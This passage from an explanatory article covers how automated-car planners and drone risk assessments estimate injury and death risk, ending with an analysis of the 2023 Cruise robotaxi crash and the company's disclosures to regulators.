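| People in the car that hits the pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.0028 | 0.00000005 |

The pedestrian and the people in the lighter car have almost the same delta-v, but their risks differ. The pedestrian is about ten times as likely to be badly hurt under the illustrative coefficients, and about four times as likely to die under the published curves. A single curve for everybody would miss this difference, so the Munich planner needs two.

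The last row shows a fault in the logistic curve. A car that hits a pedestrian barely changes speed, so the collision itself should hardly ever seriously injure its passengers. The curve still gives them a 0.28 per cent chance of serious injury, because a logistic function never reaches 0. Even at a delta-v of 0, these coefficients give about 0.25 per cent. Geisslinger acknowledges the problem but doesn't expect it to matter, since a delta-v of 0 means there is no collision. However, the pedestrian example is a collision in which the car's delta-v is close to 0. The error is small compared with the pedestrian's harm, but it could matter when a planner compares a pedestrian's slight risk with a passenger's.

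Curves of this type can also be unreliable at the high end of their range. NHTSA publishes logistic curves, based on delta-v alone, for different grades of injury, and *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) uses a set of them. Anyone with a serious injury has at least a minor one, so the curve for minor or worse injuries should never fall below the others. The paper notes that this curve fits poorly with those for more severe injuries above 85 kilometres per hour, and stops using it there.

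### One number for each person

For each road user, the risk of a trajectory is the highest product of probability and harm along it:

R(u) = max over t of [p(u, t) × H(u, t)]

R is the risk to one road user, u is the trajectory and t is the time. The risk is not always highest when a collision is most likely. In the next example, a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 16 metres per second brakes hard as it approaches a pedestrian who may be crossing. The harm values use the illustrative pedestrian coefficients, and the probabilities are invented.

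| Time | Car's speed (m/s) | Probability of a collision | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 12 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.0072 |
| 1.0 s | 8 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.0061 |
| 1.5 s | 4 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0033 |

The probability of a collision triples between the first row and the last, but the risk falls by more than half because the car is slowing down. The trajectory's risk is therefore 0.0072. A planner that used only probability would have rated the last moment as the most dangerous, even though a collision then would do the least harm.

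Keeping only the maximum can understate the chance of a collision. A pedestrian might step out now or, for an unrelated reason, a second later. If each possibility carries a 1 per cent chance of a collision, the chance of at least one is 1.99 per cent, but the maximum is still 1 per cent. The true total can lie anywhere between the maximum and the sum, depending on how the two chances are linked. Wale-Net gives a separate probability distribution for each moment and no information about how they are linked, so Geisslinger could not avoid this approximation.

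Multiplying probability by harm gives an expected value, which is one way to summarise risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compared it with three others: the worst case, the value at risk, and the average of the worst cases. Value at risk is the level that the harm will stay below with a chosen probability, such as 99.5 per cent.

Suppose trajectory A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm of 0.3, and trajectory B has a 1 in 100 chance of causing harm of 0.05. A has the lower expected harm, at 0.0003 compared with 0.0005 for B, but its worst case is 0.3 compared with 0.05 for B. A is also better on value at risk at 99.5 per cent, which is 0 for A and 0.05 for B. The paper found the same kind of reversal in its own example and concluded that no trajectory was best under every measure. Before the planner can rank trajectories, an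 engineer therefore has to pick a measure, which determines how much weight rare but severe injuries get.

For 35 trajectories and four road users, the Munich planner calculates 140 risk values. It then uses its rules for sharing risk among people to choose a trajectory.

### What the harm model leaves out on purpose

The harm model omits age, sex, property damage and any ranking of death against lifelong injury, mainly for ethical and legal reasons. Using fewer inputs also makes the calculation faster, which matters when the planner has to repeat it for every possible collision.

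A harm measure that counts all injuries of grade 3 or above (MAIS3+) alike ignores large differences in the risk of death. *A Generic Trauma Severity Computer Method Applied to Pedestrian Collisions* (2020) lists this risk as 0.8 to 2.1 per cent for grade 3, 7.9 to 10.6 per cent for grade 4, and 53.1 to 58.4 per cent for grade 5. Two collisions could therefore have the same harm value even if people would nearly always survive one and would often die in the other, so a planner that minimises MAIS3+ injuries does not necessarily minimise deaths.

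At the same delta-v, a frail pedestrian is more likely to be seriously injured than a robust one. An injury curve that ignores age gives both the same risk, which is too low for the frail pedestrian and too high for the robust one. Adding age might make the estimate more accurate, but the planner would then shift risk from frail people to robust ones, which amounts to a rule about whom to protect.

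An automated car also lacks some information for reasons unrelated to ethics. Geisslinger points out that it does not know how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting, or what safety equipment the vehicle has. These facts would improve the estimate and raise fewer objections, but the sensors do not supply them.

### Uncertainty about heading and speed

The Munich planner treats another road user's position as uncertain, but at each moment it multiplies the probability of a collision by a single harm value. The other road user's speed is also uncertain, and calculating harm from the average speed gives the wrong answer. Suppose an oncoming car is equally likely to be travelling at 10 or 20 metres per second. Its kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, and the square of the average speed is 225, while the average of the two squares is 250. A planner that used the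 average speed would underestimate the expected energy by 10 per cent.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, avoid this by combining all the uncertainties in one calculation. They define risk as expected severity:

R = ∫ s(θ, v_e, v_o) × f(x, y, θ, v_o)

Here x and y give the other road user's position relative to the car, θ is the road user's heading and v_o is the road user's speed. The car's own speed, v_e, is treated as known exactly. The function f gives the likelihood of each combination of position, heading and speed, and s gives the severity of the collision that would result. The integral covers every combination in which the outlines of the car and the other road user touch. A combination that is twice as likely, or whose collision is twice as severe, adds twice as much to the risk.

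Checking whether two rectangles touch at every possible angle takes a lot of computing, so the method covers each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles. The circles stick out beyond the bodywork, which makes the vehicle seem larger than it is. If a single circle covered a car 5 metres long and 2.2 metres wide, it would stick out by about 1.6 metres on each side. Any car overtaking a cyclist would then appear to hit the cyclist. With three circles, they stick out by about 0.3 metres.

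The circles also show which parts of the vehicles would collide. Each vehicle has three circles, for its front, middle and rear, which makes nine possible pairs. An engineer can give each pair its own severity function, and if several pairs overlap, the method averages their severities. In their demonstration, Tolksdorf and colleagues multiply a severity based on kinetic energy by a weight of 20 for a front hitting a middle, 5 for two fronts, and 1 for every other pair.

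They tested this on simulated collisions between two 1,000-kilogram cars. When one car drove at 50 kilometres per hour into the side of a stationary one, the highest risk value was 121,000 for an impact at the driver's door, 107,000 near the front and 69,000 near the rear. (The paper describes the drop from 107,000 to 69,000 as 64 per cent, but it is about 36 per cent.) These differences show that the method can distinguish between the impacts, but they depend on the chosen weights, so they are not evidence of how much worse a door impact is.

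The energy formula in the demonstration is also rough. It adds the squares of the two speeds for a head-on collision and subtracts one square from the other for a rear-end collision. At the speeds in the paper's examples, 15 and 5 metres per second, this gives 250 for the head-on collision and 200 for the rear-end one. But the energy that deforms the cars depends on the square of their relative speed, which is 400 for the head-on collision and 100 for the rear-end one. The head-on collision should therefore be four times as severe, but the formula makes it only 1.25 times as severe.

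Energy is an even poorer guide to harm when a collision involves a pedestrian. In the earlier examples, the collision between the two cars releases about 67,500 joules and the collision with the pedestrian about 3,600. By energy alone, the car collision is about 19 times as severe, yet the pedestrian is much more likely to be seriously hurt than anyone in the cars. Tolksdorf and colleagues' method can use other severity functions, so an engineer could replace energy with injury curves like those of the Munich planner. The curves would also give a separate value for each person, whereas the energy of a collision does not show who gets hurt.

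Tolksdorf and colleagues guarantee that the method never underestimates the probability of a collision, provided that the circles cover both vehicles and the assumed uncertainties are right. They do not report how far the estimates are from the true risk or compare them with real crashes. The guarantee does not apply to severity. In the side-impact examples, the calculation leaves out speeds above 15 metres per second, which make up about 23 per cent of the assumed speeds, so the result omits the most severe impacts.

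### Computing time

On a laptop, Tolksdorf and colleagues' method calculated each risk estimate in 0.26 milliseconds using two circles per vehicle and 0.43 milliseconds using three. It also needs a one-off preparation of 1.6 or 6.5 seconds, which can take place before the car sets off. Estimating severity as well as collision probability added less than 0.01 milliseconds, so a planner that already calculates collision probabilities could also account for injury with almost no extra computing time.

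Whether this is fast enough depends on how many estimates the planner needs. With 35 trajectories, 20 moments in each and five road users, it would need 3,500. At 0.43 milliseconds each, running them one after another would take about 1.5 seconds, which is too slow for a car that makes a new plan every tenth of a second. The car would have to run many estimates in parallel or skip road users who are clearly out of reach. Tolksdorf and colleagues designed their method mainly for planners that gradually improve one trajectory. Such planners may need fewer estimates.

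The Munich planner has a similar gap between claims and published evidence. In a press release, TUM (2023) quotes Geisslinger as saying that the planner chooses among thousands of possible behaviours in a fraction of a second. According to TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the public repository for the planner's code, simulating 2,000 scenarios takes around 48 hours on a machine with a graphics processor, running ten at a time, or about 14 minutes per scenario. If a scenario lasted 10 seconds and the planner made a new plan every tenth of a second, each plan would take almost 9 seconds. The code is research software that also saves detailed logs, and a version written for a car could be much faster. At the time of the press release, TUM had tested the planner only in simulation, but it intended to try the software on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR, according to the German science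 news service idw.

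## How is the harm from a falling drone estimated?

Drone engineers usually estimate how many people a flight is likely to kill per hour in the air. The Munich planner rates the danger to each road user that the car has detected. Somebody planning a drone flight cannot know who will be underneath, so the estimate has to cover anyone who might be. Engineers call it third-party risk, meaning the risk an aircraft imposes on people who have no part in the flight. Jiang, Blom and Rattanagraikanakorn (2024), in *Enhancing safety feedback to the design of small, unmanned aircraft*, give the standard formula:

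D = λ × ρ × (1 − s) × A × P

D is the expected number of deaths per flight hour, and λ is the crash rate per flight hour. The density ρ is the number of people per square metre, and s is the share of them who have shelter, such as a roof. A is the critical area, the ground area within which the crash could seriously hurt or kill a person. P is the chance that a person struck by the drone dies.

Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 flight hours (λ = 10⁻⁴) over a suburb with 0.002 people per square metre, or 2,000 per square kilometre. Half of them are sheltered indoors, the critical area is 10 square metres, and a person hit by the drone has a 0.3 chance of dying. The average crash hits 0.002 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.01 people and kills 0.003. Multiplying by the crash rate gives 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per flight hour, or one death in about 3.3 million hours. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a tenfold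 error in any one of them causes a tenfold error in the result.

### How often drones fail, and where they come down

Few drone types have flown long enough under the same conditions to give a reliable crash rate. *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (la Cour-Harbo, 2018) reviews earlier work and cites military crash rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 flight hours. A student team calculated about 2 catastrophic failures per 100 hours for a small research aircraft, then rebuilt it, which lowered the calculated rate to 0.76.

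The landing place depends on the kind of failure. La Cour-Harbo models four:

- In a ballistic descent, the drone loses most of its lift, perhaps because a wing breaks off, and falls like a thrown stone.
- In an uncontrolled glide, the airframe is intact but has neither thrust nor steering.
- In a parachute descent, the drone drifts down under an open parachute.
- In a flyaway, the operator loses control while the autopilot keeps the drone stable, and it may fly on until its fuel runs out.

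For each kind, the method maps how likely the drone is to land in each small square of ground. It then shifts the map by the wind speed multiplied by the descent time. A drone that glides 12 metres forward for every metre it descends will cover 1,200 metres from a height of 100 metres. At 16 metres per second this takes 75 seconds, during which a 7-metre-per-second wind carries it 525 metres. If la Cour-Harbo's example aircraft dropped from the same height, it would land in about 5 seconds, and the same wind would move it only about 35 metres. Since nobody knows the exact descent time, the method repeats the shift for many possible times and averages the maps, giving more weight to the more likely times.

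The next step is to multiply the chance of landing in each square by the number of people there. La Cour-Harbo built a population map from Danish addresses, placing 2.17 people at each. Some addresses are businesses, so the map's total is about 7.2 million people, although Denmark then had 5.75 million. The map also shows where people live, and on a weekday morning they may be far from home.

An estimate can account for shelter in two ways. La Cour-Harbo assumes that only 30 per cent of people are exposed to most kinds of crash. Primatesta, Rizzo and la Cour-Harbo, in *Ground risk map for Unmanned Aircraft in Urban Environments*, instead lower the chance of death according to shelter, which they rate from 0 for open ground to 10 for industrial buildings. An impact of 250 joules has a 0.38 chance of killing a person at level 2 and a 0.025 chance at level 10. They warn against using both methods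 together, because that would count the same shelter twice.

### How large an area the drone sweeps

A drone descending at a shallow angle can hit a standing person well before it reaches the ground. At 35 degrees, it is below the height of a 1.8-metre person for the last 2.6 metres it travels horizontally before landing. At 10 degrees, that distance is about 10 metres. The drone may then slide along the ground and hit somebody's legs.

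The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities, turned this geometry into a model of critical area. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), from the European Union's aviation safety agency, give the version for drones between 1 and 8 metres across:

A = 0.6 × [2r × (glide + slide) + πr²]

Here r is half the drone's width plus 0.3 metres for the radius of a person. The glide is the distance the drone covers below head height, always calculated at an angle of 35 degrees. The slide is the distance the drone travels along the ground before its energy falls to 290 joules. The factor of 0.6 allows for obstacles that would stop the drone.

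JARUS chose its limit of 290 joules for blows to the limbs, which a sliding drone would mostly hit. The limit would be far too high for a child sitting on the grass. The injury table that la Cour-Harbo uses for parachute descents gives a 90 per cent chance of death at only 194 joules, but it describes a different kind of impact.

A multirotor that loses power has no wings to glide on, so it usually falls steeply. For multirotors and helicopters that would hit the ground at more than 60 degrees, EASA offers a second model, A = F × πr². The safety factor F accounts for bouncing, flying rotor blades and debris. F is 2.3 for drones that would land with less than 12 kilojoules of energy, and rises to 7 for those that would land with the most energy.

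The table applies both formulas to two invented multirotors. EASA's default for any drone between 1 and 3 metres across is 65 square metres.

| Drone | JARUS model | High-impact-angle model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m across, 10 kg, cruising at 15 m/s | 7.8 m² | 12.2 m² |
| 3 m across, 20 kg, cruising at 25 m/s | 33 m² | 23 m² |

The newer model gives a smaller area than the JARUS model for the faster drone because it leaves out a slide of about 10 metres. It gives a larger area for the slower drone because that drone would hardly slide under the JARUS model, and the JARUS formula also reduces the area by 40 per cent for obstacles. An operator may use either model if the drone qualifies for the steep one, but must then stay above the minimum height from which the drone would fall steeply enough.

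### How likely a person is to die

Injury models give widely different results even for a single small drone. Jiang and colleagues compared three models for a 1.21-kilogram DJI Phantom III quadcopter falling onto a standing man at 18 metres per second, with about 196 joules of kinetic energy. The models gave chances of death of 1.0, 0.706 and 0.188.

The highest figure comes from a curve that American range-safety officials fitted to military data on blast and debris. On this curve, a 75-joule blow to the head has a 50% chance of causing death, and a 196-joule blow is almost certain to. The lowest figure comes from the blunt criterion, which researchers developed for projectiles. The criterion divides the energy by the width of the object and by measures of the body part, so a wide drone counts as less deadly than a narrow object with the same energy. The middle figure comes from a computer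 simulation of the drone and the body, in which the drone is upside down and hits the exact centre of the head.

Jiang and colleagues object to multiplying any of these figures by a critical area, because this treats a glancing blow from a rotor arm as if it were a direct hit. They simulated the collision again and again, moving the drone 2 centimetres sideways each time, and added up the chance of death over all the positions:

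Q = ∫ P(death | offset) d(offset)

Q replaces A × P in the risk formula. It is the equivalent area of ground if everyone inside it died and no one outside it did. For the vertical fall, Q is 0.012 square metres, a square about 11 centimetres on each side. A common geometric model gives this drone a critical area of 0.33 square metres. Multiplying that by the three chances of death gives between 0.06 and 0.33 square metres, or roughly 5 to 28 times Q.

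The simulation also suggests that a shallower descent does not necessarily make a crash deadlier. When the drone descended at 60 degrees instead of vertically, the geometric area tripled, but Q fell slightly, to 0.010. Most of the extra area came from blows to the chest and abdomen, which rarely killed, and the drone tended to tumble off the head instead of bouncing back. The drone's orientation mattered far more. Turning it over raised Q from about 0.001 to 0.013, because the camera mount underneath absorbs much of the energy if it hits first.

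These results cover one light quadcopter and an average-sized standing man, and the simulation stops when the drone touches the ground. Such differences matter less with a heavier aircraft. The fixed-wing Penguin C in la Cour-Harbo's example weighs 16 kilograms and carries about 160 joules even when descending under a parachute at 4.5 metres per second. According to the injury table for parachute descents, an impact with that energy is more likely than not to kill the person the aircraft lands on.

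### Risk along a route and across a city

La Cour-Harbo applied the whole method to an imaginary delivery flight of about 180 kilometres between the Danish cities of Kolding and Aalborg. The calculation moves along the route in steps of 25 metres to 1 kilometre, depending on the kind of failure, and estimates what would happen if the aircraft failed at each step. The table gives the average results for the original route and for one that goes around the towns.

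| Kind of descent | Assumed failures per flight hour | Deaths per flight hour, original route | Deaths per flight hour, avoiding towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic | 1 in 125 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Uncontrolled glide | 1 in 150 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Parachute | 1 in 100 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Flyaway | 1 in 200 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All four | about 1 in 34 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

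Avoiding the towns reduces the total risk to a fifth. La Cour-Harbo routed the original flight over towns to show this effect, so an operator whose route was already sensible would gain less. The detour does not reduce the risk from flyaways, which can end hundreds of kilometres away, so their share of the total rises from 7 to about 35 per cent.

The parachute contributes most to the risk on the original route, partly because la Cour-Harbo assumed that it would open more often than the other failures would happen, and that twice the share of people would be exposed to it. The glide is the most dangerous failure when it happens, with about 3.3 expected deaths per 100,000 failures, compared with 2.7 for the parachute. La Cour-Harbo describes some of the inputs as "pure guesswork" and thinks the results could be wrong by a factor of ten.

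A risk map shows the result of the same calculation for every point in an area, so that an operator can compare routes. Primatesta and colleagues made one for about 14 square kilometres of central Turin by combining layers for population, shelter, building height and no-fly zones. For each square of the map, the software assumes a failure directly above it, works out where the drone would land in each kind of descent, and adds up the four risks. A square's value is therefore the danger of flying over it, so an empty square can have a high value if a drone failing above it would glide into a crowded one several streets away.

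Primatesta and colleagues used an invented but realistic population layer for their Turin map, so it demonstrates the method but does not measure the city's real risk. They suggest using mobile phone data to track where people are through the day. A flat map also applies to only one flying height. In *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations*, Gao, Clarke and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to three dimensions, using a model of central Chicago. They set a limit on risk and calculate the minimum height over each point at which a drone would stay within it. Route-planning software can then treat everything below that height as solid ground.

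### The port drone in Rotterdam

The Port of Rotterdam Authority wanted drones to help its patrol boats look for oil spills and other irregularities. *Modeling and Simulation of Third Party Risk of an Unmanned Aircraft* (Vettorato, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, estimated the risk these flights would pose to people on the ground. The planned aircraft weighs 12 kilograms and has a wingspan of 2.4 metres. It would take off vertically, then fly a 100-kilometre circuit on fixed wings at a height of 120 metres.

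Vettorato simulated 500,000 complete power failures at random moments of the flight. In each one, the thrust dropped to zero, the steering stopped working, and the drone glided to the ground. Vettorato counted the crashes in each 10-metre square to map where the drone was likely to land, then combined the map with estimates of how many people would be there during working hours. The estimated risk was 3.84 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per flight hour, almost four times the limit of 10⁻⁶ that JARUS had proposed. Most of the risk came from the end of the circuit nearest the city.

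The figure is high mainly because the aircraft glides at a shallow angle. It travels about 13.5 metres forward for every metre it descends, an angle of about 4 degrees, so it covers 24.7 metres between head height and the ground. Adding the aircraft's length, a 1-metre stopping distance and a small margin makes a strip 27.6 metres long. With the wingspan and margins, the strip is 3 metres wide, so the critical area is 83.1 square metres. By the same formula, a descent at 60 degrees would give about 12 square metres. Vettorato puts the aircraft's critical area at about eighty times that of the multirotor in an earlier Delft study of parcel delivery.

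Changing only the area model is enough to bring the drone's estimated risk close to the limit. JARUS assumes a glide angle of 35 degrees for every gliding aircraft, steeper than this drone's 4 degrees. At the drone's speed of 100 kilometres per hour, the JARUS formula gives an area of about 30 square metres, which would lower the risk to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. La Cour-Harbo's method would lower it much further, because it counts only the space a person takes up, 0.6 square metres for a glide, and ignores the width of the aircraft. Vettorato's area is nearly 140 times larger for an aircraft of similar weight.

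Some of the other assumptions raise the Rotterdam estimate and some lower it. Vettorato treats half the people in buildings as unprotected and assumes that everyone the aircraft strikes dies. With these inputs, a crash onto housing would kill 0.8 people on average, which is hard to believe of a 12-kilogram drone hitting a roof. The thesis also lowers the estimate by counting only one kind of failure and using a low failure rate, 9.14 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That rate came from a study of how reliable a drone would need to be to meet a safety target, not from measured failures. Vettorato also cites a study of a similar railway-inspection flight that used 10⁻³, which would make the risk about 11 times higher. The finding that the risk is four times the limit is therefore weak, but the comparison between gliding and falling steeply doesn't depend on the failure rate.

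### Choosing where to crash

All these calculations help an operator before take-off, and they assume that nobody can steer the aircraft once it has failed. Gao and colleagues list earlier papers that used risk maps to plan flights, none of which modelled whether the drone could recover from a failure. Yet many failing drones can still be partly controlled. A multirotor with a nearly empty battery can still fly a short distance, and a fixed-wing aircraft whose motor has stopped can steer its glide as long as its control surfaces have power.

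Once a crash is certain, the crash rate no longer matters, because it is the same for every place the drone could come down. The remaining terms give the expected deaths at each site:

deaths per crash = ρ × (1 − s) × A × P

Suppose the drone from the first example, with a critical area of 10 square metres and a 0.3 chance of killing a person it strikes, can reach either a park lawn or a car park. The lawn has 0.02 people per square metre, all in the open, so a crash there would kill 0.02 × 1 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.06 people on average. The car park has 0.001 people per square metre, half of them inside cars, so a crash there would kill 0.001 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.0015 people on average, one-fortieth as many.

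If the drone would hit the ground the same way at both sites, the critical area and the chance of death also cancel out. The car park is forty times safer whether the chance of death is 0.188 or 1.0. Choosing a site can therefore be more reliable than estimating the risk of a whole flight, because the software needs only the relative number of exposed people. However, the formula counts drivers as sheltered and ignores any crash that a drone hitting the windscreen would cause.

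The terms do not cancel if the drone would descend differently at each site. The Rotterdam aircraft has a critical area of 83 square metres in a shallow glide and about 12 in a steep descent. If it could come down steeply on nearby ground but only glide into a distant field, the field would be the better choice only if it had fewer than one-seventh as many exposed people per square metre.

The drone may also fail to reach its chosen site. Suppose the car park lies beyond a shopping street with 0.1 people per square metre, none of them sheltered. A crash in the street would kill 0.3 people on average. If the drone has a 10 per cent chance of falling short, aiming for the car park would cause an average of 0.9 × 0.0015 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.031 deaths, half the figure for the lawn. Above a 20 per cent chance of falling short, the lawn becomes the better choice. At that point the decision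 depends more on how accurately the software estimates the damaged drone's range than on how accurately it estimates injuries.

Wind has a large effect on that range. From a height of 100 metres, the Danish aircraft could glide 1,200 metres in still air, but only 675 metres into a 7-metre-per-second headwind and 1,725 metres with the same wind behind it. The shallow glide that makes a fixed-wing drone sweep a large area also lets it reach many more places, provided it can steer. By Vettorato's figures, open ground around the port has about one-hundredth as many exposed people per square metre as housing, so landing there instead of on housing would more than make up for the larger critical area. A Phantom III whose motors all stop at 100 metres hits the ground in about 7 seconds and can't steer on the way down.

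Researchers have worked on separate parts of this problem for years. La Cour-Harbo cites methods for finding a landing area automatically, calculating whether an aircraft can glide there in the wind, and planning a path without thrust. NASA's Safe2Ditch combines several of these tasks on board a small drone. It has a stored list of possible crash sites and selects one the drone can still reach. As the drone approaches, the software checks camera images for people or vehicles and picks another site if the first is occupied.

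The stored list serves as the density term in the formula, and the camera corrects it. A drone that can steer needs the layers beneath a risk map like the one for Turin, which show how many people are at each possible landing point and how well they are sheltered. The finished map is unsuitable because its values describe the danger of flying over a place without control. Even good layers will miss a market that opened in the car park that morning, so the drone must make a last check with its camera. The later it checks, the fewer alternatives remain. From a height of 100 metres, an aircraft that glides 12 metres for each metre it descends can reach a site 1,200 metres away. If the camera first shows the market stalls when the aircraft is at 30 metres, the next site must be within 360 metres.

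## How far can the estimates be trusted?

A small error in one estimate can lead a planner to choose the worse of two manoeuvres. Suppose manoeuvre X has a collision probability of 0.10 and a harm of 0.30, which gives a risk of 0.030. Manoeuvre Y has a probability of 0.04 and a harm of 0.60, which gives a risk of 0.024, so the planner chooses Y. If Y's true probability is 0.06, its risk is 0.036 and X was the better choice.

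Y no longer has the lower risk if its true probability exceeds 0.05, so an error of just over one percentage point is enough to change the choice. Smaller errors can also change it in combination. If Y's true probability is 10 per cent higher than the estimate and its true harm is 15 per cent higher, its risk is 0.044 × 0.69 = 0.0304, which is higher than X's. Either error alone would leave Y with the lower risk.

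An error that affects both manoeuvres equally does not change which one the planner chooses. If every harm value is 20 per cent too low, Y still has the lower risk. But if the planner has a maximum acceptable risk, values that are too low may lead it to accept a trajectory whose true risk exceeds that limit.

When two risks are this close, choosing the wrong one adds fairly little harm. In the example, it adds 0.006 to the risk, or six serious injuries in every 1,000 such choices. The most harm comes from errors that make an estimate completely wrong, such as failing to detect a person.

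### Errors from sensing to scoring

If the car fails to detect a person, its risk estimates for every trajectory leave that person out, however good the injury model is. If it detects the person but misclassifies them, it uses the wrong harm value. For example, under the illustrative injury curves from the section on cars, a pedestrian hit at 10 metres per second has an estimated harm of 0.24. If the software misclassifies the pedestrian as a 1,500-kilogram car, it calculates about half the delta-v and uses the curve for people in vehicles, so the estimated harm falls to less than 0.01.

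The software also has to guess the mass of another vehicle, because it cannot tell from a camera whether a van is loaded or empty. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car and a van collide at a relative speed of 15 metres per second. If the software assumes that the van weighs 2,000 kilograms, it estimates the harm to the people in the car at 0.021. If the van is fully loaded and weighs 3,500 kilograms, the correct figure is 0.033, about 60 per cent higher.

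Not knowing how many people are in the van matters even more. If each person has a 0.02 probability of serious injury, the crash would seriously injure 0.02 people on average if the driver is alone and 0.10 if there are five people on board.

Predictions of movement can be wrong even when the software accounts for uncertainty. Tolksdorf and colleagues assume that errors in another road user's position, heading and speed are independent. But a cyclist who swerves round a pothole changes all three at once, so the method may underestimate the probability of the combination that leads to a crash.

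Limited computing time is another source of error. Some planners estimate risk by simulating many possible futures at random and counting the collisions, a method that Tolksdorf and colleagues describe as a significant computational burden. If the true probability of a collision is 0.01 and the planner has time for only 100 simulations, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains a collision and the planner rates the trajectory as free of risk. The planner would need about 10,000 simulations of that one trajectory to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the true probability.

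### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In San Francisco, errors of this kind led a robotaxi to drag a woman along the street. The car belonged to Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission.

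At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The table gives the sequence of events from Exponent's reconstruction.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
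|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking. The robotaxi was travelling at 28 km/h in the next lane. |
| 1.17 s before | She came off the Nissan. |
| 0.78 s before | She landed in the robotaxi's lane. |
| 0.25 s before | The robotaxi began to brake and steer right. |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h. |
| 0.23 s after | Its left front wheel ran over her. |
| 1.78 s after | It stopped. |
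| 1.83 s after | It moved off again to pull over. |
| 8.8 s after | It stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h. |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only by braking at the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking later might have reduced her injuries, but Exponent did not calculate by how much. The robotaxi slowed by less than 1 kilometre per hour before it hit her.

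The software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it planned the car's own path without considering what would happen if they collided. The Munich planner has a similar gap, since it calculates only collisions involving the automated car.

According to Exponent, a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. This assumes the driver did not expect a hazard and needed 2 to 3 seconds to react, plus at least 1.1 seconds to brake. For an expected hazard, Exponent gives a reaction time of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. A driver who was already watching the Nissan approach her, and who braked when it hit her, could therefore have stopped within the 2.9 seconds available. This does not refute Exponent, because many drivers would have had no reason to brake for a person in another lane, but it suggests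 that a car that predicted collisions between other road users could have done better.

### Why the car moved off again

After the impact, Cruise's software on board the robotaxi assessed the consequences of the crash. It ranked each collision by how likely it was to have injured someone, based on factors such as the type of object and which side of the car had hit it. More severe collisions called for an emergency stop, and less severe ones for a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car pulled over to the outermost lane, away from traffic.

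By the moment of impact, the software no longer classified the woman as a pedestrian. This did not affect its response, because Cruise had programmed it to treat anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user. But the software misjudged her position. It estimated the point of impact from tracking data collected just before the collision, when the lidar detected only her raised leg. The leg was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This made the car pull over instead of staying where it was.

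The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stopped there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

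An injury curve based on delta-v would not have given the car a reason to stay still. At 12 kilometres per hour, the illustrative curve gives a pedestrian a harm of only about 0.05. It models only the impact and has no term for dragging someone under the car.

The car should have stayed still even if a side impact was the more likely explanation. Suppose dragging a person has a harm of 0.5, and staying in the lane carries a 1 per cent chance that another vehicle hits the robotaxi, with a harm of 0.1. The risk of staying is then 0.001, so moving is worse if the chance that someone is under the car is more than 0.001/0.5, or 1 in 500. The car had hit an unidentified object, so there were no grounds for putting the chance that low. On a motorway, where a stationary car might have a 20 per cent chance of causing a crash with a harm of 0.3, moving would be the better choice unless the chance that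 someone was under the car was above 12 per cent.

### What Cruise changed and what it disclosed

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023, two days after the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permit. The company recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as a tendency to pull over after a collision when the car should stay still, which could increase the risk of injury. Cruise wrote that its new software would have kept the car still after the 2 October collision. In a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise said it had installed the update in its supervised test fleet.

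The recall dealt with what the car does after a collision. NHTSA had also opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crossings. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff.

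Much of the damage to the company came from what it left out of its account. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. In meetings with regulators that day, staff relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it themselves. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel blamed bad leadership and judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead.

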